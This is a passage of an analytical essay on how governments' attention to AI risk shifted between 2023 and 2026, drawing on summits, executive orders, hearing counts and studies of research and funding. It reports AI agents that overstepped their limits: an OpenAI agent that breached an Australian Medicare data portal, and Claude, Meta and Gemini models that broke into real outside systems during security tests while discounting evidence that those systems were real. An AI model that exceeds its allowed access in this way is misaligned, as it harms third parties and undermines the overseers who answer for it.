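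India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The United States joined more than 80 other countries in signing the New Delhi Declaration, according to MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026). The declaration favors "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk notes is close to the Trump administration's position. At the summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, according to The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States had refused to sign in Paris, and it probably signed in New Delhi more because the text was different than because its views had changed.

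In September 2026, the G20 group of large economies similarly opened *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in July the United Nations secretary-general still called for a worldwide system of governance, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

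### The White House accord

By then the Trump administration had become more interested in frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which worried officials in Washington and Brussels. In May CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*.

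On June 2 Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most powerful models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* compares this to the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked, although Biden's was mandatory. In the order's opening, Trump still criticizes "overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledges that advanced AI creates new national security problems.

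The accord followed on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the promises legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

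The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each agreed to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. There is no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could hire an auditor before anyone has agreed on the standards to audit against. But if the companies keep their promises, they should have outside auditors a year before Illinois starts to require them.

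On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) reports that the order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI. The official term therefore covers even a program that sorts job applications, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for something far more capable than people.

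The change had no immediate legal effect because it left existing legal definitions alone, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. But it makes official statements harder to interpret. An official who promises to "speed up Super Intelligence" could mean building machines that outperform every scientist or buying translation software for a passport office. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still saying "AI" in December.

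### Measuring attention

Summits and speeches are easy to cherry-pick, so researchers also count hearings, laws and regulations. The figures below come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*.

| Measure | Earlier count | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 | 102 |
| Federal regulations on AI | 1 in 2016 | 58 |
| State laws on AI | Fewer than 10 in 2020 | 150 |
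| National laws on AI in G20 countries | 0 in 2016 | 11 |

The number of witnesses rose sevenfold in the year after ChatGPT appeared and was still high in 2025. In Paris, politicians therefore changed what they said about AI but did not lose interest in it. State legislatures were also busier than ever in 2025, while the federal government was removing rules.

None of these counts measures how strict governments were. The federal figure includes orders that removed duties from companies, because Stanford HAI counts any regulatory action about AI. Major and minor laws each count once. The state figure includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it would fall if states switched to another term, even if they passed just as many AI laws.

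The counts also do little to separate near-term from long-term concerns. Of the 283 witnesses who appeared at House hearings on AI between 2017 and 2025, 49 discussed national security and defense, 20 discussed users' risks and rights, and 18 discussed privacy and legal questions. The largest group, 60 witnesses, discussed "general AI governance", which could include loss of control, discrimination or both.

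Classifying laws by the risks they address should give a better answer. AGORA, the archive of AI laws, tags each document this way. Researchers at MIT have compiled a separate list of AI risks in seven domains, such as discrimination, misinformation and misuse. They have worked with AGORA's staff to classify hundreds of the archive's documents with a language model. These classifications can show which risks lawmakers mention often and which they ignore.

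The number of documents that mention a concern is much weaker evidence of priorities. Suppose 60 of 100 documents mention discrimination and 20 mention loss of control. The 60 might be mostly resolutions with no legal force, while the 20 might put heavy duties on frontier developers. AGORA also includes unenacted proposals, such as the one in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). MIT's domains mix near-term and long-term concerns. Its domain for AI system safety includes both machines that pursue their own goals and ordinary programs that are unreliable. To compare the two kinds of concern, a researcher would have to use the narrower categories within each domain, count only enacted laws, and record what each law requires.

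### Visible victims and existing regulators

Attention may have shifted because politicians respond to harm when they can see who suffered it. In September 2025, parents of teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified to a US Senate subcommittee. The next month, California's governor signed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act, which gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, after a victim reports them.

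This also helps explain why efforts to restrict discrimination by software have had less success in legislatures. An applicant who doesn't know a program treated her unfairly can't testify about it. Colorado's law against such discrimination never took effect, while laws on chatbots and fake images, whose victims can often be identified, moved quickly.

But the governments at Bletchley discussed catastrophes that had no victims, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Britain and the United States also had no established regulator for frontier models, so they had to create institutes for them. Both institutes survived a change of government and were renamed, and CAISI was ready to sign testing agreements when officials became worried about Mythos. This supports Baum's view that lasting institutions are worth creating before anyone knows exactly what they will have to do.

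### Short electoral horizons

Politicians may also neglect distant risks because voters don't reward them for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with presidential election results, county by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million a year on preparation.

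By that estimate, moving $100 million from relief to preparation would prevent $1.5 billion of damage, but the president would lose votes by doing so. The study was observational, so counties that received more money may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. If voters undervalue preparation for familiar disasters such as floods and hurricanes, they may undervalue preparation for AI catastrophes even more.

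A politician might wait to act on the risk of a catastrophe because it probably won't happen before they leave office, even if the long-term risk to the country is large. If a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the chance is about 8 percent over a four-year term and 45 percent over 30 years.

Short electoral horizons can explain why governments do too little about long-term risks, but not why their attention changed, since elections were no further apart in 2023 than in 2016 or 2025. Short horizons may help explain the form of the response, because summits, voluntary promises and a small institute cost voters almost nothing. The incentive to wait would be much weaker if dangerous AI could arrive within a single electoral term.

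### Focusing events

Politicians had, however, just seen new events. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the policy agenda. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, found that such events matter more when organized groups are ready to use them. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued that policy changes when officials recognize a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the political mood is favorable, all at the same time.

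For example, Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The accident made further delay embarrassing, and 17 months later Congress passed a law that drew on those years of argument.

ChatGPT's release was also a focusing event, although it was not a disaster. It let millions of people, including politicians, try a general-purpose model. Researchers who had worried about AGI for years already had proposals, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The release and these existing proposals explain the sudden policy attention in 2023 better than voters' time horizons or visible victims do.

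The 2026 incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, are a harder test because they did real damage, though not much. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government was not told until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was preparing tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

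This case fits the theory well. The government took no action until it learned of the breach, and ministers acted soon afterward. The small amount of damage apparently mattered less than the kind of system involved and OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach.

The second set of incidents happened during companies' own security tests. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the Internet. The company concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta confirmed a similar intrusion in August, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during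 testing* (2026). Google confirmed others in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

That month Nextgov, which covers technology in the US government, also reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The White House accord came 20 days after Anthropic's last disclosure. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), linked the renaming of AI on the same day to calls to restrain its development.

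The timing suggests that the incidents contributed to the accord, but that same summer OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, company employees asked for ways to slow AI research, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Trump's June order also came before any of Anthropic's disclosures. It followed Mythos, whose capabilities had alarmed officials.

Governments also responded differently to similar events. Australia and the United States both learned of intrusions into government systems, but Australia began to prepare tougher rules while the United States obtained voluntary promises. When the White House announced the promises, Vance praised working with companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In Kingdon's terms, both governments had recognized a problem, but the political mood was different.

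It is too early to say whether the incidents will lead to binding American laws. The oil spill law took 17 months, and by December 2026 the first AI disclosures were less than six months old. But the incidents have already changed the argument, because people worried about loss of control can now point to systems that broke into other people's computers instead of relying on hypothetical scenarios.

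### Expert access and lobbying

Companies increasingly explain to politicians what events in AI mean. According to Stanford HAI, their share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 13 percent in 2017–18 to 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, while academics' share fell from 26 to 15 percent and government witnesses' share from 35 to 10 percent. Congress has good reason to question companies because they build nearly all the frontier models, but they also have an interest in how those questions are answered.

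Companies may have influenced a particular rule in the June order. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to new models. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR is a lobbying firm, but the accounting firm EY also reports the cut from 90 days to 30. The cut is evidence of influence but not proof, because officials may have had their own reasons for shortening the period.

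Few critics of the AI industry get the kind of White House access that its leaders do. On the day of the accord, Trump had nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders to lunch there to discuss AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, reports an experiment on what kind of message gets a legislator's attention. The researchers worked with The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, to email more than 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly varied whether each email told a story about AI, gave expert information, or, for comparison, contained only general material. They also varied whether it presented AI as an ethical and social issue or an economic and technological one. They then recorded whether legislators clicked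 on links and signed up for a webinar.

Emails with stories or expert information got more engagement than general emails, and stories worked about as well as expertise. Neither way of presenting the issue had a clear advantage. This is encouraging for groups without technical staff, since a good account of one person's experience can compete with a technical briefing. It also suggests that legislators are not simply indifferent to the ethical side of AI.

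The experiment is limited because clicking a link takes a few seconds and commits a legislator to nothing. The emails also went out before ChatGPT was released, when there was less competition for legislators' attention on AI. A lobbyist who meets officials repeatedly while they draft a rule has opportunities to influence it that one email can't provide.

### Rivalry between states

Competition with China is the explanation that best fits the change in 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January of that year, and R1 briefly matched the best American model in February, the month of the Paris summit. By March 2026 the best American model led by only 2.7 percent on the comparison Stanford HAI uses. A government that believes it could lose its lead will be reluctant to slow its own companies.

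American officials use this argument openly. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race and intends to win it, and claims that whoever builds the largest AI industry will set the world's standards. In December 2025 Trump cited the aim of global dominance to justify an order against state AI laws. The order created a task force to challenge such laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' cooperation, though it made exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

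Rivalry with China can sustain attention to dangerous models as well as reduce it. An official who sees China as a threat has reason to worry that it could steal an American model or use one for cyberattacks. This may be why concerns about frontier models survived in Washington and London mainly as a matter of security. The June order and Britain's renamed institute both cover the most capable models but don't treat AI's effects on fairness or work as part of the same problem.

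China and the United States were already rivals in 2023, yet both signed the Bletchley declaration that year. Their rivalry became more important when the technical gap narrowed and a new American administration made winning the AI race its priority. But rivalry does not explain why Washington returned to safety audits in 2026, while the race continued. Focusing events and the models' growing abilities explain that better.

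### Do companies use AGI to steer policy?

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that these companies benefit from talk about future AI. In its view, the promise of AGI attracts investment, makes AI's present direction seem inevitable, and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about current systems because a much more important technology is supposedly about to arrive. According to AI Now, warnings about extinction have a similar effect, since they present flawed products as immensely powerful and encourage a race with China.

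AI Now also worries about who counts as an expert. If AGI is going to transform every hospital and school, the people building it seem qualified to advise on medicine and education. Nurses and parents become people to whom change happens, although they know much more about those places. Salvaggio makes the related argument that companies tempt politicians facing difficult problems by offering one solution to all of them. He advises officials to be especially suspicious of AGI-centered policies that companies support.

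There is some evidence for this. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models. The following month *TIME* reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied EU officials to weaken the AI Act, including by arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system. Altman was asking for rules on future models while his company resisted rules that could have applied to an existing one. According to a report that AI Now cites, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits. Trump's order against state laws is further evidence, because it used the AI race to justify attacking rules about present harms.

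But the concern began outside the companies. Good wrote about uncontrollable machines in 1965, 50 years before OpenAI was founded, and Bostrom and Russell made their arguments at universities. The March 2023 letter asked the leading companies to stop their most valuable work. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, left Google that spring to talk freely about the dangers. Outside groups have also asked for more scrutiny than companies or the White House offered. In September 2026, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

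AI companies don't always emphasize the danger of AI. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates opposed to strict AI rules. This spending would make little sense if frightening politicians reliably produced rules that companies liked. Companies, and sometimes people within the same company, want different things from the government.

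Later results have also undermined part of AI Now's argument. The institute cited scholars who thought language models could only rearrange what people had already created, and it treated tests of mathematical ability as poor evidence of progress. Models have since produced original proofs for famous problems. This makes warnings about more capable systems harder to dismiss as marketing, even when the companies selling those systems repeat them.

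The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that companies have influenced what governments do about frontier AI more than whether governments worry about it. Researchers and the models' abilities created much of the concern, but the American response in 2026 was a shortened review that companies can decline and an accord without penalties. If the White House published the review framework, as the advocates asked, along with the companies' comments on the drafts, it would be easier to judge how much companies shaped those terms.

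## Since 2023: whether long-term worries crowd out present harms

AI Now's charge that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore current systems is a version of an older complaint. Kate Crawford called superintelligence a distraction in 2016, and many others said the same after the open letter of March 2023. That letter's first footnote cited a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written the paper, objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI were "real and present", and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. They thought it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

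The complaint that long-term worries crowd out present harms is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a committee holds 10 hearings on AI one year, all about discrimination, and the next year holds 12 on discrimination and 20 on loss of control. Discrimination's share has fallen from 100 percent to 38 percent, but the number of hearings on it has risen. If the committee would otherwise have held 15 hearings on discrimination, worry about loss of control crowded out three. If it would have held only eight, the general alarm about AI produced four extra.

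The claim also covers four different things, and it could be true of some and false of others:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about catastrophes worry less about present harms.
- **Research:** scientists who would have studied present harms study future ones.
- **Money:** funders pay for long-term work with money that present harms would have received.
- **Law-making:** legislatures and agencies do less about present harms than they would have done.

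### The case from AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, makes the strongest version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to the outsized attention AGI gets and to a style of reasoning that they think guarantees it.

They criticize longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If 10 trillion people might live in the future, a project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves 10,000 lives on average, more than a hospital that saves 1,000. But if the project really cuts the chance by one in 100 billion, it saves only 100, fewer than the hospital. Nobody can measure the difference between those two probabilities, so the calculation is much less exact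 than it looks. AlgorithmWatch adds that rights don't fit into such a calculation at all. A person's right not to suffer discrimination is supposed to hold even when violating it would produce a larger expected benefit.

Loi and colleagues conclude that the two sides can't cooperate while longtermists reason this way, because "one framework is designed to override the other". This is a good objection to people who rely on the calculation, but many people who worry about AI catastrophes don't need the calculation, because they think killing everyone now alive would be bad enough. They still have to guess how likely that is, and so does anyone who claims the chance is practically zero.

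AlgorithmWatch also thinks longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, like Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then be unable to cooperate against an existential threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse.

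### Gebru and Torres on the origins of AGI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further, arguing in a 2024 paper that the drive to build AGI has its roots in the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements behind that drive, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's institute, DAIR, the result is systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power, built by people who use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. In Time magazine's account, Gebru and Torres also argue that these ideologies lead people to tolerate inequality and poverty if doing so makes a good outcome from AI slightly more likely.

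The history can't settle whether the danger is real, because the strength of Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't depend on who thought of it first. Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is better, and doesn't rely on the history. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols. A hospital can test a program for reading chest scans by running it on thousands of scans with known diagnoses, but nobody can write an equivalent test for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

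That recommendation is also closer to the views of people who fear losing control of AGI than the rest of the paper suggests. Many of them would like companies to build AI only for defined tasks.

### Public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, recruited through a website that pays study participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

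Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI catastrophes, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

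The table gives the estimated effects of reading about catastrophes.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophes | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
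| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 effects were zero, the usual 5 percent cutoff would produce three or four false positives by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upward.

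If reading about catastrophes distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In May, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance after adjustment. In the larger June experiment, that rating rose slightly. The unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a real drop of 0.42 is unlikely, at least among Americans. The paper's title is still a little stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

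Participants in June also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, whatever they had read. But they read five headlines in one sitting, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do.

Applying the result to governments raises a bigger problem. A reader can rate bias 9 out of 10 and extinction 8, since a high rating for one doesn't limit the other, but a committee has a limited number of days for hearings. Legislators also listen to party leaders, staff, donors and lobbyists as well as voters. Suppose an AI company briefs a committee's chair, who then moves three hearings from hiring software to loss of control. If voters remained as concerned about hiring software as before, opinion polls would not show this shift.

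*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Answering that question would take an experiment on legislators or their staff. Schiff and Schiff came closest when they emailed state legislators, but they recorded clicks and sign-ups and did not test whether hearing about catastrophes made anyone less interested in bias.

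### Research effort

The best evidence on research comes from *Whose Safety?* (2026) by Silva and Oduro, who think crowding out is a serious problem. They used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. A second model gave the same result for 98 percent of papers on whether they belonged in either safety or ethics.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
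| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |

Safety research overtook ethics research in 2025, but ethics still grew faster than the conferences did. The two fields' combined share rose by about seven percentage points, so the share of other machine learning research fell by the same amount. If safety drew researchers away from other work, they probably came from those other areas. These counts can't rule out that ethics would have grown even faster without safety.

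Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with race. The number of papers focusing on it rose from 17 to 69, roughly in line with the growth in ethics papers overall, but only eight of the 2,182 safety papers in their data mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that part of this gap comes from their definitions, which class most work on social bias as ethics. They also examined the vocabulary of all 254 papers focused on race, across all fields, and found that only three described racial harm as a safety problem. A government that asked only safety researchers for advice would therefore hear very little about racial discrimination.

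Not all safety research is about long-term risks, though. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacking models to find their weaknesses, and training them to behave made up 72 percent of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found something similar in an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and sorted the 383 papers they reviewed into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a program that misclassifies a blurred image, and the smallest with undesirable behavior, including the few papers on existential risk. But their search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of work on blurred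 images, and they left out the online forums where people discuss much of the long-term work. The true share of long-term research is probably higher than either count suggests.

Other studies have measured how separate the two communities are. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking those who had written together. More than 80 percent of collaborations in this network stayed within one field. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

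Some of their other numbers are less striking than they look. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the fields, which makes the connection look fragile, but the figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels. Most of the effect therefore comes from how researchers collaborate in general. About half of the authors in the network had also used terms from both fields.

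Roytburg and Miller left out citations, which they consider a noisier measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined references in their larger collection of 3,555 papers and found that 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never referred to the other field. About 1.5 percent of ethics papers rejected the other field's framing outright, compared with 0.3 percent of safety papers. The complaint about distraction comes mostly from ethics researchers, as one would expect if they were losing out or believed they were.

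This separation is not evidence of competition. Heart surgeons and dermatologists also rarely write papers together, and they don't compete for patients. If anything, a wide gap makes it less likely that safety is recruiting people from ethics. Researchers could use Roytburg and Miller's data to help test this by counting how many people who published on ethics in 2020 had switched to safety by 2025. That count would still miss students who would have chosen ethics but went straight into safety.

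### Money

Viktoriya Krakovna (2018), an AI safety researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* that immediate and longer-term AI safety work mostly did not compete for money. She argued that donors such as Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) cared specifically about advanced AI and would be unlikely to give the same money to research on current systems alone. She compared the funding to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". The institute's first grants had also included some work on current economic and legal problems.

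She thought the same of people, since those who care most about social justice will probably study biased algorithms, and those who care most about the distant future, superintelligence. But she conceded the point about media attention and said she would be happy if journalists stopped writing about superintelligence altogether.

AlgorithmWatch replies that the pools of funding are very different sizes. It says Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The notes to the online version of AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* trace that figure to a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, so it is one funder's total from three years ago and doesn't show current spending.

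Money for present concerns has grown too. In November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten American foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest, including protecting workers and democratic rights. In October 2025, a group of ten foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network launched Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security. These pledges came after fears of extinction had become front-page news. They may include money the foundations would have spent anyway, but they fit Krakovna's view better than the idea that the total amount of funding is fixed.

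Her argument works less well for public money. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, with other governments, companies and charities. Unlike Musk, a science ministry has no special attachment to superintelligence, and could have spent its share on studying errors in welfare software, or on something unrelated, such as fusion. Companies face a similar choice when they assign work to their safety staff, and AlgorithmWatch worries that research on existential risk leaves too few resources for problems such as chatbots that manipulate people emotionally.

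Krakovna was also writing when long-term safety was a tiny field. Her claim that the "brain drain" had been negligible so far was easier to believe then, two years before the 34 safety papers of 2020, than it is now. A total for one foundation is far from enough to settle the question, which would take a list of grants, government programs and company budgets, sorted by the problem each one addresses and going back to before 2023.

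### Law-making

AlgorithmWatch's best example of political influence comes from the US Senate. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a technology adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy, including a series of "Insight Forums" with outside experts. The placement provided real access to policymaking, which a small civil rights group would have wanted too.

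Evidence that present harms got less attention as a result is harder to find. One of the nine forums held in late 2023 was about doomsday scenarios. The others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy, and AI in high-impact areas like health care. Congress then failed to pass a comprehensive law on any of these subjects, so on this evidence both kinds of concern did about equally badly.

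Some policies have addressed both present harms and long-term risks. The EU's AI Act regulates both hiring software and the most capable models, and President Biden's 2023 order covered large training runs and workplace surveillance. People could support either one for different reasons. In Illinois, a law against AI discrimination in employment took effect in January 2026, and the governor signed the state's law on frontier AI that July.

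California's record is more mixed, but in 2024 the state, if anything, put present harms first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive models, objecting that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. In the weeks before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including several on election deepfakes and fake intimate images.

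In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the narrower frontier law, and in October he signed the law on companion chatbots. But in October he also vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers about software used to hire, discipline or fire them. Newsom said the notice requirements were too broad and would cover harmless tools, and he pointed to the state privacy agency's own rules on automated decisions. Neither reason involves superintelligence, which weakens the case for reading the signing of SB 53 and the veto of SB 7 as a sign that long-term worries crowd out present harms.

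The clearest example of a present concern losing priority is at Britain's AI institute, which dropped bias from its work in 2025. But the institute shifted its focus to national security, including the use of AI in crime and cyberattacks, which are also present problems.

Pressure to reduce the cost of regulation explains why the EU and Colorado delayed or weakened rules on present harms better than fear of catastrophe does. The EU postponed its rules for hiring software but not its duties for the most capable models, citing late technical standards and the cost to companies. Colorado weakened its law against discrimination after businesses objected to the burden of complying.

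Policymakers can also drop both concerns at once. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American AI institute, had sent its research partners new instructions that no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness." The agency now wanted work on reducing "ideological bias" and on economic competitiveness. Neither concern gained from the other's removal, which suggests that long-term and present concerns don't simply compete for the same attention.

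Attention to long-term risks could also crowd out present harms in the safety rules themselves. Silva and Oduro point out that most frontier companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for discriminatory harm, so a model that treated Black users much worse would not trigger any action under them. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions, and NVIDIA's framework sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee. California's SB 53 requires frameworks only for catastrophic risks, so a company can leave discrimination out and still comply. Discrimination law still applies to the company's customers, but the company's own testers have less reason to look for the problem.

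Legislators are aware of the argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee in Britain said that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, but accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Groups known for long-term worries also work on present harms. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter, on training crisis counselors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions.

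These are only a handful of cases, and someone else could choose different ones. A stronger test would compare similar state legislatures before and after some of them introduced a frontier AI bill, counting the committee hours, staff and enacted laws devoted to discrimination, privacy and unsafe products. A drop only in the states with frontier bills would be the first good evidence that long-term worries had crowded out legislative work on present harms.
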